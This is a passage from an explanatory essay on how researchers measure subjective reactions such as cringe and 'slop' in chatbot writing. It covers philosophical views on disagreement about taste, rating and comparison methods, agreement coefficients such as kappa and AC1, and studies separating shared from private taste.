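- **Indexical relativists** think Ana means only that the letter makes her cringe, and Ben only that it doesn't make him cringe. Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree, which makes it odd that they argue.
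- **Genuine relativists**, including Kölbel, hold that one and the same claim can be true relative to Ana and false relative to Ben. The mistake to avoid is believing something that isn't true from one's own perspective.

*The Limits of Faultless Disagreement* (Baker, 2014) names Kölbel and the linguist Peter Lasersohn as prominent defenders of faultless disagreement. Lasersohn holds that the truth of a claim of taste depends on a judge, as well as on the facts and the time. The philosopher John MacFarlane holds that it depends on the standards of whoever assesses the claim. MacFarlane's view helps explain why someone who mocked the letter at fourteen might say at forty that she had been wrong, and not only that her taste had changed.

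Neither examples nor surveys have settled the dispute. According to *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, philosophers have used the same examples for and against each of the main theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) defends Immanuel Kant's claim that people expect others to agree with them about beauty, though not about whether they like a wine. Some experimental philosophers have used questionnaires to challenge the view that people think judgements of beauty can be correct. *Aesthetic Judgment* replies that people are often poor at describing their own practice. This may be true, but if so, questionnaires can show very little about the question. Cringe probably falls between wine and beauty. People try to talk each other out of it ("he meant it kindly"), but they rarely say that someone who didn't cringe was mistaken.

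Kölbel doesn't claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. One person may have forgotten what the object looked like. Similarly, a rater may have missed that the user's father had just died, and even a relativist can discard that rater's verdict.

Whether researchers should average readers' labels depends on which theory is right. The two annotators who marked annoying uses of "rather than" seldom chose the same ones. A realist would treat their labels as two unreliable readings of the same fact, and would expect averaging over more annotators to bring researchers closer to it. A relativist would say there may be two facts, one for each annotator, and that an average could match neither annotator's reaction. Researchers can leave the question open by recording which reader gave each label, since publishing only the average partly decides it.

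### How much the words can settle

Even without an answer key in the text, a quality that shows only in readers' reactions can depend on how the text is written, just as a glass breaks when dropped because of how it is made. Simoniti argues that aesthetic qualities are similar powers of objects, as real as the poisonousness of lead. In one of his examples, a jaded Leonardo scholar feels less in front of the *Mona Lisa* than a tourist does, but sees its qualities better. If Simoniti is right, a rater who has stopped wincing at "you're not broken" could still be a good judge of whether it would make other people wince. Researchers can test this by asking her to predict other people's reactions.

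His metaphysics is controversial, but much of this holds without it. Most philosophers accept that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its other features, so two things can't differ in beauty unless they also differ in some other way. They disagree over which features count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that makes "guernicas". These have the colours and shapes of Picasso's painting *Guernica*, but their surfaces bulge like relief maps. To people who took it for a guernica, Picasso's flat version might look lifeless or dull instead of violent. In *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism*, Matthen similarly argues that two intrinsically similar objects can have different value for audiences from different cultures.

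So the words are one of at least three things that matter:

chance of cringing = f(text, reader, situation)

Whether a reply is cringeworthy depends on the reader and the situation as well as the words. Together, these might determine how likely the reply is to make a particular kind of reader cringe. If a researcher keeps the reader and the situation fixed, any difference in how likely two replies are to make that reader cringe has to come from the text.

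It doesn't follow that anyone can write down a rule. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg pointed out that no purely descriptive statement about a work guarantees that he will like it more. Another philosopher, John Bender, proposed that critics rely instead on the tendency of certain features to make works better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a critic who called a work "probably good" would sound as though she hadn't experienced it. That may be a fair objection to Bender's account of critics, but a program that predicts readers' reactions has not, in fact, experienced the work.

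A feature that tends to make a reader cringe can be strong evidence that she will, and still leave the result almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 replies make a certain reader cringe, and that reassurance she didn't ask for appears in 50 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. Finding the reassurance in a reply then raises the chance that she will cringe from 10% to about 53% (50 of 95).

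Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume took the key as proof of their delicate taste. It does prove that they detected something real, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. Analysing a text has the same limit. A count can show that a reader who complains of repetition has noticed a real pattern, but she may be the only reader who minds it.

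### What a measurement could aim at

The simplest thing to measure is **actual reactions**, meaning how the intended readers respond in ordinary use. This is the right measure if a developer wants to know how many users wince at its chatbot. Researchers can get the answer wrong, for instance by asking the wrong people, but a reader's reaction can't be mistaken, because the reaction itself is what they are measuring, even if it comes from a misreading.

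A more selective target is the reactions of **well-placed readers**, who have seen the whole conversation, understand the situation, belong to the intended audience or can imagine belonging to it, and have nothing to gain from their answer. Researchers can specify most of this in advance and check it. The readers don't have to be professional critics, and whether experts react differently from other people is a separate, empirical question. But each requirement makes the panel less like the product's users, many of whom skim.

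The most ambitious target is **merited reactions**, the ones a text deserves. The philosopher Susan Wolf points out that most people seem to enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, though *Middlemarch* is the better novel. A chatbot's flattery raises the same problem, because a user can sincerely love a compliment that their question didn't deserve. In a survey of actual reactions, that would count in the chatbot's favour. Well-placed readers might recognise the compliment as undeserved, but even their agreement would only be evidence about what it merits. Someone would still have to give reasons for that judgment, which others could dispute. AI systems may also change what their readers like, which would make high ratings weaker evidence of merit.

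Researchers can at least ask about the reaction and the judgement separately, with questions such as "Did this make you cringe?" and "Does it deserve that reaction?" A teenager who laughed at the love letter could answer yes to the first and, after learning that the letter was private, no to the second.

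## How are readers asked, and how far do they agree?

To find out whether a reply made readers cringe, researchers ask them to rate it with a number, choose the worse of two replies, mark the words responsible, or write a paragraph about their reaction. Each method misses something that another would record. Readers disagree a good deal whichever method researchers use, which may mean that they react differently or only that the researchers asked them badly.

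### Ratings and their averages

Telephone engineers have long had to measure a quality that depends on people's opinions, because a line is only good enough if callers think so. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, standardised the methods. The version in force is P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). In the best-known test, listeners hear short recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average of a recording's N ratings is its mean opinion score, or MOS:

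MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Speech researchers now use the same score for synthetic voices, and a panel's average rating of a chatbot's tone works the same way.

An average doesn't show how readers split. A reply averages 3 out of 5 if ten readers all give it a 3, but also if five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. In *QoE Beyond the MOS*, Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues argue that a mean alone isn't enough for many applications. A developer worried about cringe should probably look first at how many readers gave the lowest ratings.

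People also use scales differently. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) describes raters who are lenient or harsh, and others who stick to part of the scale or favour its extremes. One of its remedies is to calculate the average difference between a rater's scores and other people's scores for the same recordings, then subtract it from each of the rater's scores. If a rater's scores average 0.8 points below everyone else's, each one goes up by 0.8.

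This makes sense if Ana hears the same crackle on the line as the others but has a harsher idea of "fair". But if she is rating cringe, she may actually wince more than other people do, and the correction would then delete part of what the researchers wanted to know. Her ratings alone can't distinguish a harsher standard from a stronger reaction.

The wording of the question also matters, and researchers often don't report it. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed papers from two speech conferences and found that most did not report the scale's labels, its increments or the instructions to listeners. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated how natural a voice sounded or its overall quality. The same problem arises with text. "Is this reply well written?", "Did it annoy you?" and "Would it annoy most people?" are different questions, and a reader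 could answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

### What else the reader has just seen

A rating also depends on what else is in the test. People tend to use the whole scale however good or bad the examples are, a tendency called range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*) measured the effect by building on an earlier test, in which 304 listeners had rated speech from 187 sources, mostly synthesis systems but also some human speakers. They ran four new tests with 200 new listeners, keeping only the best-rated half of the sources, then about a quarter, an eighth and the top 11.

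In the original test, no listener gave the lowest rating to a recording from the 11 top-scoring systems. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many of the recordings a 1. The largest drop in a system's score was 1.28 points on the five-point scale. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because Cooper and Yamagishi picked the systems by their original scores, and a system that had scored too high by chance would be likely to score lower in any second test. The listeners did keep some absolute standard, since they still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

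The same bias may explain why scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesis system, fell over time. Cooper and Yamagishi note that researchers reported a MOS of 4.53 for it in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one plausible reason for the decline is that competing systems had improved.

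All of this evidence comes from speech. If it carries over to text, removing a chatbot's most embarrassing replies might improve its cringe score only slightly, because the panel would start giving the worst ratings to less embarrassing ones. Including the same few old replies in every panel would give readers a fixed point of comparison, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which listeners always heard the same reference samples, and their scores still shifted with the proportion of good and bad recordings in the rest of the test.

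A narrow range makes small differences easier to see. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11, only 2 differed by a statistically significant amount in the original test, compared with 25 when listeners heard only those 11.

Order can also affect ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi list recency among the known biases of listening tests, and a warm reply may well seem restrained straight after a gushing one. Researchers can shuffle the order for each reader, which spreads the effect evenly across the replies but doesn't remove it from any single rating. The order of the questions is harder to shuffle, and readers who have just listed a text's faults will probably judge it more harshly overall than readers who give their verdict first.

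### Choosing between two texts

ITU's *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993), the forerunner of P.800, also included a degradation test, in which listeners compare a recording with a clean original. A chatbot's reply has no clean original, but researchers can show readers two replies to the same message and ask which is better, or which made them cringe more. Readers then don't have to decide what a score of 4 means, and a harsh reader and a lenient one can give the same answer.

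Researchers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a score s and assumes that the chance of a reader preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The chance that a reader prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A is one point ahead, and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Researchers find the scores that make the observed choices most probable, then use them to predict comparisons that nobody made. For example, if readers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C equally often, A must be two points ahead of C, so readers should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. Developers commonly train reward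 models with the same formula.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A ranking of a hundred replies therefore can't show whether readers find all of them unbearable. P(A preferred to B) = 73% is also ambiguous. Every reader might lean slightly towards A, or 73% of readers might always choose A while the other 27% can't stand it.

The model works worst when readers have fundamentally different tastes. Suppose a third of readers rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the model's best fit gives the replies equal scores. Those scores would make readers with firm but conflicting tastes look as if they had no preference.

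### Marks in the margin and whole paragraphs

Researchers can ask readers to highlight the passages that bother them and label each one with a reason. This helps a developer work out which words to change, which ratings and choices don't identify. Highlighting works well for a phrase like "you're not broken", but less well for a condolence letter that is slightly too cheerful throughout, or for a reply whose fault is something it leaves out.

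Free comments can cover those cases. The most famous collection is in *Practical Criticism* (1929), by the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards. For some years he handed out poems, four at a time, without the poets' names. He hinted that they were perhaps a mixed lot and otherwise tried not to influence anyone. A week later he collected anonymous comments, which he called protocols, from the roughly 60% of his audience who chose to write any. The book covers thirteen poems, which Richards had given to some four hundred students, according to its publisher. Most were studying English, and all but a few had read every poem at least four times.

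Despite this care, many of the readers failed to work out what the poems plainly said. Richards thought this the most disturbing result and put it first in his list of ten difficulties readers had. Others included memories that a poem happened to stir up, ready-made emotions that it triggered, and theories about what poetry ought to be. A rating would have recorded none of these difficulties. A student who disliked a poem because he had misunderstood its grammar would have counted the same as one who understood it and found it sentimental.

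In an appendix, Richards estimated how many comments were for and against each poem:

| Poem by | For | Against | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Christina Rossetti | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| John Donne | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| D. H. Lawrence | 19% | 66% | 15% |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow | 5% | 92% | 3% |

Of the thirteen poems I. A. Richards gave his students, Pellew's was the most popular, and Longfellow's was the only one on which the readers nearly agreed. Bredin, in *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism*, quotes an account that called the results "horrifying" because students had praised minor magazine poets over Donne, Hopkins and Rossetti. The figures are less extreme, at least for Rossetti, whose poem more students liked than disliked.

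Richards told readers not to rely on the percentages. He wrote that people had such different reasons for liking or disliking a poem that no count of them could mean much. For example, a survey would have recorded two admirers of the first poem as agreeing, although one praised its gentle motion and the other heard a speaker so carried away that the words nearly fell over each other.

The drawback of protocols is that someone has to condense them. Richards printed only extracts, and admitted that he gave the least space to vague and undecided comments because they were dull. He tried to be fair, but a reader of the book can't check his selection, and a developer with 50,000 user comments would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

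### What counts as agreement?

Suppose two readers each judge the same 100 texts, and each calls 36 of them slop. They give the same verdict on 60.

| | Second reader: slop | Second reader: not slop |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: slop** | 16 | 20 |
| **First reader: not slop** | 20 | 44 |

Sixty per cent sounds like moderate agreement, but two people who picked their 36 texts at random would do nearly as well. They would both say "slop" about 0.36 × 0.36 = 13% of the time and both say "not slop" about 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time, so they would agree on 54% of texts. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Most of them have the form

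coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common one, calculates chance agreement as above:

κ = (0.60 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.13

Of the 36 texts that the first reader called slop, the second also picked 16, where chance would have given about 13.

Kappa behaves strangely when one verdict is very rare. If both readers call almost everything acceptable, chance agreement is already close to 100%, and a handful of disagreements can drag kappa down. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, to avoid this. He assumed that readers guess only on texts they find hard to classify, and that few texts are hard when nearly all belong in one category. If π is the average share of texts that the readers call slop, his chance agreement is 2π(1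 − π), which shrinks towards zero as slop becomes rarer. In this example it is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.46, so

AC1 = (0.60 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.26

The same 100 pairs of answers therefore give an agreement of 0.60, 0.26 or 0.13. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they rest on different assumptions about how often two readers would agree by chance. A published coefficient means little unless the researchers also report how often each reader gave each answer.

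### Three copy-editors look for slop

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure a quality of this kind in AI writing. The researchers first asked 19 people in language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define slop. Eleven had already heard the word in connection with AI. Nine definitions mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned false claims, seven mentioned repetition, and only three mentioned tone. The researchers sorted the answers into seven codes under three themes: how useful the information is, how good it is, and how well the text is written.

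The researchers then hired five professional copy-editors for a pilot and kept three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience. The texts were news articles, some by people and some by AI models, and short AI-written answers to search queries. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the offending passages and gave each a code. Each editor judged 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three judged, so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

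On average, between 65% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with what another had highlighted. That figure overstates their agreement, because the measure doesn't correct for chance and gives a perfect score wherever neither editor highlighted anything. There must have been many such places, since the second editor highlighted fewer than four passages per article on average.

Their overall verdicts barely agreed. Over all the shared texts, kappa for the three pairs of editors ran from −0.12 to 0.11, where a negative value means less agreement than chance. On the news articles alone, the values were −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. The codes did a little better, as these figures for news show:

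| Code | What the editors marked | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | Material that is off the point | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Structure | Repetition and formula | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | Passages that are hard to follow | 0.13 | 0.39 |
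| Tone | Unnatural phrasing, wordiness, jargon or an unsuitable voice | −0.11 | 0.20 |

The editors agreed most about facts and least about tone, whichever coefficient is used. When Shaib and colleagues included the search answers, kappa for tone was 0.01. Their code for tone is so broad that two editors would count as agreeing if one marked a paragraph for jargon and the other marked it for sounding stiff, so the true agreement about tonal miscalibration could be even lower.

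Shaib and colleagues warn that the kappas for the overall verdict look poor because few texts were slop. They are right about kappa in general, as their density ratings show. For density, the first two editors had an AC1 of 0.94 but a kappa of only 0.37. Those figures are consistent with the editors disagreeing about just 3 of the 55 shared texts and both seeing the problem in only one.

But slop wasn't rare in these texts, since the editors gave that label to about a third of them. If the two readers in the earlier example had each called half the texts slop and still agreed on 60%, their kappa would have been 0.20 instead of 0.13, so a prevalence of 36% lowers kappa only slightly. AC1, which is meant to correct for prevalence, was low as well. On the news articles it was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42 for the three pairs of editors, which implies that they gave the same verdict on roughly 51%, 60%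 and 68% of articles. Two editors who each labeled a random third of the articles slop would have agreed on about 55%. Over all the shared texts, the implied agreement is only about 50% to 57%. Low prevalence therefore can't be the main explanation, and the simplest description is that the editors hardly agreed. With 55 texts, though, each kappa has a margin of error of almost 0.3 either way, so somewhat better agreement is still possible.

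The researchers also checked which codes predicted an editor's verdict. All seven did across the whole collection, and relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors. In news, the significant predictors were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In the search answers, which averaged 55 words, they were factuality and structure. This seems sensible, since someone who asks a factual question mainly wants a correct and orderly answer, while the writer of a long article has more opportunity to bore the reader.

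Shaib and colleagues take these results as support for their seven codes. That is a little generous, because the instructions told editors to highlight passages if they had judged the text to be slop. They could also highlight passages in other texts, but some link between marks and verdicts was built into the task. (The researchers also gave the same guide to several language models, whose verdicts matched the editors' even less well.)

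### Noise or a real difference?

Such low agreement could be mostly noise. The editors may have been tired or unsure what "slop" meant. If so, better instructions would help them agree. The guide defined slop as "some combination" of being generic, wordy, inaccurate, irrelevant and so on, without saying how much of each was enough. After the pilot, the editors found that most of their disagreements came from terminology and from different ideas about how much to mark, as one would expect if the task was unclear. The third editor then highlighted about 12.6 passages per news article, compared with 5.9 and 3.7 for the other two.

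The other possible explanation is that the editors did see the texts differently. They had already had three rounds of guided discussion, which should have cleared up most confusion about terms. The first editor's verdicts were associated with problems of density, relevance, factuality and bias. Density was the only significant predictor of the second editor's verdicts, and no code significantly predicted the third's. The first two editors agreed fairly well about which texts contained false claims (a kappa of 0.51) and somewhat about bias, density and coherence, yet their overall verdicts on news articles agreed less than chance would predict. They seem to have noticed many of the same faults but disagreed about which ones make an article bad.

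I expect both interpretations are partly true, but we can't tell the proportion from these data because Shaib and colleagues report no repeat judgements. The obvious way to find out is to ask the same reader about the same text twice, a few weeks apart.

Suppose the two readers who agreed on 60% of texts each take the test again. If each also agrees with her own earlier verdicts only 60% of the time, noise is enough to explain everything, and there is no reason to think their tastes differ. Now suppose each agrees with herself 82% of the time. That is what would happen if a reader had a settled verdict on every text and reported the wrong one 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two such readers with identical tastes would also agree with each other on 82% of texts. If their settled verdicts differ on a share d of the texts, they will agree on

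0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d

of them. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives d ≈ 0.34, so the two would truly differ about one text in three.

Readers who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Readers who have grown tired of a phrase in the meantime may give a different answer, and this real change in their reaction would look like noise. A longer gap between the two questions reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

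Researchers can test the instructions separately by giving a short guide to half the readers, chosen at random, and a detailed one with practice examples to the rest. If the second group agrees more, unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. But higher agreement isn't always an improvement. If a guide told readers to call a text slop whenever it contained two or more stock phrases, almost any group would agree, because they would be counting phrases instead of reporting what they thought of the text. The two annotators of "rather than" only had to mark whatever annoyed them, and although they seldom agreed, their marks did record their own annoyance.

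It helps to limit the detailed guide to things readers could get wrong, such as who wrote the message and what the user had asked for, and to leave the reaction to the readers. When two readers still disagree, a researcher can ask each of them why, as Richards did, and then point out anything they missed. A reader who then withdraws her complaint had misjudged the situation, but better instructions won't help if she understands it and still dislikes the text. If enough readers judge enough texts more than once, researchers can also estimate how much of the variation comes from the readers, from the texts, and from inconsistency in each reader's answers.

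## How much of the reaction comes from the text, and how much from the reader?

Researchers estimate these shares by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = general mean + text + reader + pairing + circumstances + noise

Suppose Ana rates the tone of a condolence letter 2 out of 7, and the general mean, over all readers and letters, is 4. Readers like this letter a little less than the average letter (−0.5), and Ana rates everything a little harshly (−0.3). She also dislikes this letter in particular, perhaps because it reminds her of one from her insurance company (−0.8). This is the pairing effect, which comes from the combination of Ana and this letter. Her belief that a chatbot wrote the letter is one of the circumstances, and it lowers her rating further (−0.3). The remaining difference is random variation, since she might have answered slightly differently on another day (−0.1).

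Nobody can extract these numbers from a single rating, but repeated ratings by many readers show how much each kind of effect varies. Generalizability theory is the method for estimating this variation, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to ratings by language models. The variance of the text effects measures shared taste, and the variance of the pairing effects measures private taste. Together they make up stable taste, the differences between texts that reappear when the same reader rates them again.

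Take invented variances of 0.2 for the text, 0.4 for the pairing and 0.1 for noise, so that two thirds of stable taste is private. If n readers each rate every text once, in the same circumstances, the reliability of their average as a way of ranking the texts is

reliability = 0.2 / (0.2 + (0.4 + 0.1)/n)

The average ratings from two panels of the same size should correlate at roughly 0.29 with one reader per panel, 0.80 with ten and 0.95 with fifty. Ana's general harshness doesn't affect these correlations, because it lowers all her ratings equally. It would matter if each reader saw only some of the texts, since some texts might get harsher readers than others.

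Adding readers helps because their private tastes cancel out in the average. Asking one reader ten times would reduce only the noise, so reliability would rise only from 0.29 to 0.33. Kishore's simulated data show the same pattern for language models. Running one model five times with the same prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts reached 0.88.

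So a panel of fifty can produce a dependable ranking that describes few of its members well. In this example, even the average of infinitely many readers would correlate only about 0.58 with one reader's stable taste. If the effects follow bell curves and we pick two texts at random, a reader will prefer the one with the higher average about 70% of the time, and two readers will agree with each other about 61% of the time. Ana's single rating is good evidence of her own stable taste, which accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 in variance, or 86%, but poor evidence of how much other people will like the text.

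*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* found a similar pattern with photographs. It repeatedly split a large group of raters into random halves, and the halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at only about 0.40. The first figure alone could easily mislead a reader into thinking that nearly everyone finds the same pictures beautiful.

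### Faces, paintings and poems

The psychologist Hönekopp introduced this way of separating shared from private taste, using ratings of how attractive faces are. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) reports that he found about equal amounts of each. He summarised the split in a beholder index, which is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste.

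Leder and colleagues used his method on abstract paintings as well as faces. They recruited 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale and did it all again a week later. Half of the women rated according to their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
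| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Pairing of woman and picture (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Woman's general generosity | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| **Beholder index** | 0.74 | 0.36 |

If we count each reader's tendency to rate high or low overall as part of private taste, the indices rise to 0.79 and 0.44. We can't tell from the data whether we should, since readers who give low ratings may have strict standards or may really dislike what they rated.

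The reliability formula also fits the figures for paintings. It predicts a correlation of about 0.19 between two women's ratings, and a reliability of 0.92 for the average of 47 women's ratings. Leder and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.21 and a reliability of 0.92.

They asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and judge how much people in general would like each picture. For faces, this second group's average answers correlated at 0.98 with the first group's actual ratings. For paintings, the correlation was 0.64 and the beholder index was 0.68, so the second group disagreed about what other people like almost as much as the first group disagreed about what they themselves liked. The second group also overestimated other people's ratings by 0.7 to 0.8 points. If text is more like paintings than faces, a developer who asks raters what "most users" would think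 will get answers that contain a lot of private taste and are probably too favorable.

A beholder index depends on which faces or paintings people are asked to rate. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* points out that Hönekopp's split depended considerably on how varied the faces were. In the invented example above, adding some incoherent letters to the set might raise the variance of the text effects from 0.2 to 0.8. The private share of stable taste would then fall from two thirds to one third, although nobody's taste had changed. The private share should rise when a developer compares two versions of a competent chatbot, because neither writes gibberish and readers have less to agree on.

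Vessel and colleagues asked people to rate pictures of faces, landscapes, architecture and art, and to press keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). By both measures, people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* gives scores for how closely each person's ratings agreed with those of the rest of the group: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Noise also lowers these scores, so they don't cleanly separate shared taste from private taste.

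Vessel suggests that people agree more about faces and landscapes because those judgements are more likely to affect everyday decisions. If he is right, readers should agree more about a chatbot's instructions for resetting a router than about its poems. That seems plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Shared taste doesn't prove that the text itself has a merit or fault. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, notes that people may agree because they have had similar experiences. Kishore's simulation gave the language models, but not the human raters, a tendency to reward longer answers. Because every model shared this tendency, the method wrongly counted it as a real difference between the answers. Similarly, a panel of people who were all tired of "you're not broken" would agree that it grates, but readers who had never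 used a chatbot might not mind it.

The closest of these studies to AI writing is about poetry. For *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry*, Belfi, Vessel and Starr (2017) asked more than 400 people to rate poems (Max Planck Society, *Pictures in your head*). The study used 111 haiku and 16 sonnets (Missouri S&T, *Research offers insight into poetry’s aesthetic appeal*). Readers disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing, but generally agreed about whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative. How vivid a reader found the imagery best predicted how much that reader liked the poem.

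Readers can agree about what a text is like without agreeing on whether they like it. Nearly all readers might recognise a reply as warm, for example, but disagree about whether it is too warm. How much they agree also depends on the quality they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters' judgements of gender correlated at 0.79 with each other's and at 0.87 with their own earlier ones. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62. Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives a rough estimate of how much of raters' stable judgement is shared, which is 91% for gender and 60% for dominance.

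### Trained readers and general readers

Readers with similar training can share tastes that other people don't have. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers from American master's programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. The trained readers also wrote the human excerpts, but never judged their own. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, after seeing a passage by the original author, the one closer to that author's style.

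In the first part, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison and, in brackets, how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpts | Judgement | Trained readers | General readers |
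|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the choices behind them. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers have to choose one of two, this squares the ordinary odds. If p is the chance of choosing the AI excerpt,

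odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The percentages for fine-tuned excerpts are the researchers' own, and those for prompted excerpts were calculated with this formula. Trained readers chose the human excerpt a little less than three times as often as the AI one, although the odds ratio of 0.13 could be misread as a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing.

On quality, trained readers preferred the human excerpts to the prompted AI ones, while general readers preferred the AI ones. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, general readers by a wider margin. This suggests that the trained readers disliked how the models usually wrote, rather than machine-written text as such. Results from an AI detector support this interpretation, since it recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, the higher the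 detector's AI score, the less the trained readers liked the text. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever it was detecting.

The trained readers also agreed with one another far more. For prompted excerpts, their kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, against 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers. By a rough calculation, three trained readers judge quality about as reliably as 19 general readers, although the two groups' judgments reflect different tastes. After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained readers' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, even though they chose the AI excerpt only 58% of the time. They now agreed on which AI excerpts were good, rather than on the AI being worse overall.

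Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes. Carelessness could also explain it, since either one would lower kappa. The general readers clearly preferred AI text, which shows that they shared some taste, but not that their disagreements were also due to taste. The researchers paid trained readers $75 to $100 for ten comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour, which may have affected how carefully each group read.

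Expertise doesn't always produce agreement. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, art history students agreed with each other about the aesthetic effects of artworks no more than psychology students did. The creative-writing readers may have agreed because their programmes teach a more uniform taste, or mostly because they had learned to recognise a chatbot's style.

Differences between readers may also explain why earlier studies contradict each other about whether AI writes better fiction than people. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue this in *The Reader is the Metric*, which combines five datasets covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories. But the studies they review also differ in their writers. The literary experts compared AI with professional authors, while some of the general readers compared it with average writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because both their groups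 judged the same pairs.

### The same words with another author's name

Ana rated the condolence letter lower partly because she believed a chatbot wrote it. Researchers can measure the effect of such a belief by keeping the words the same and changing only the author's name.

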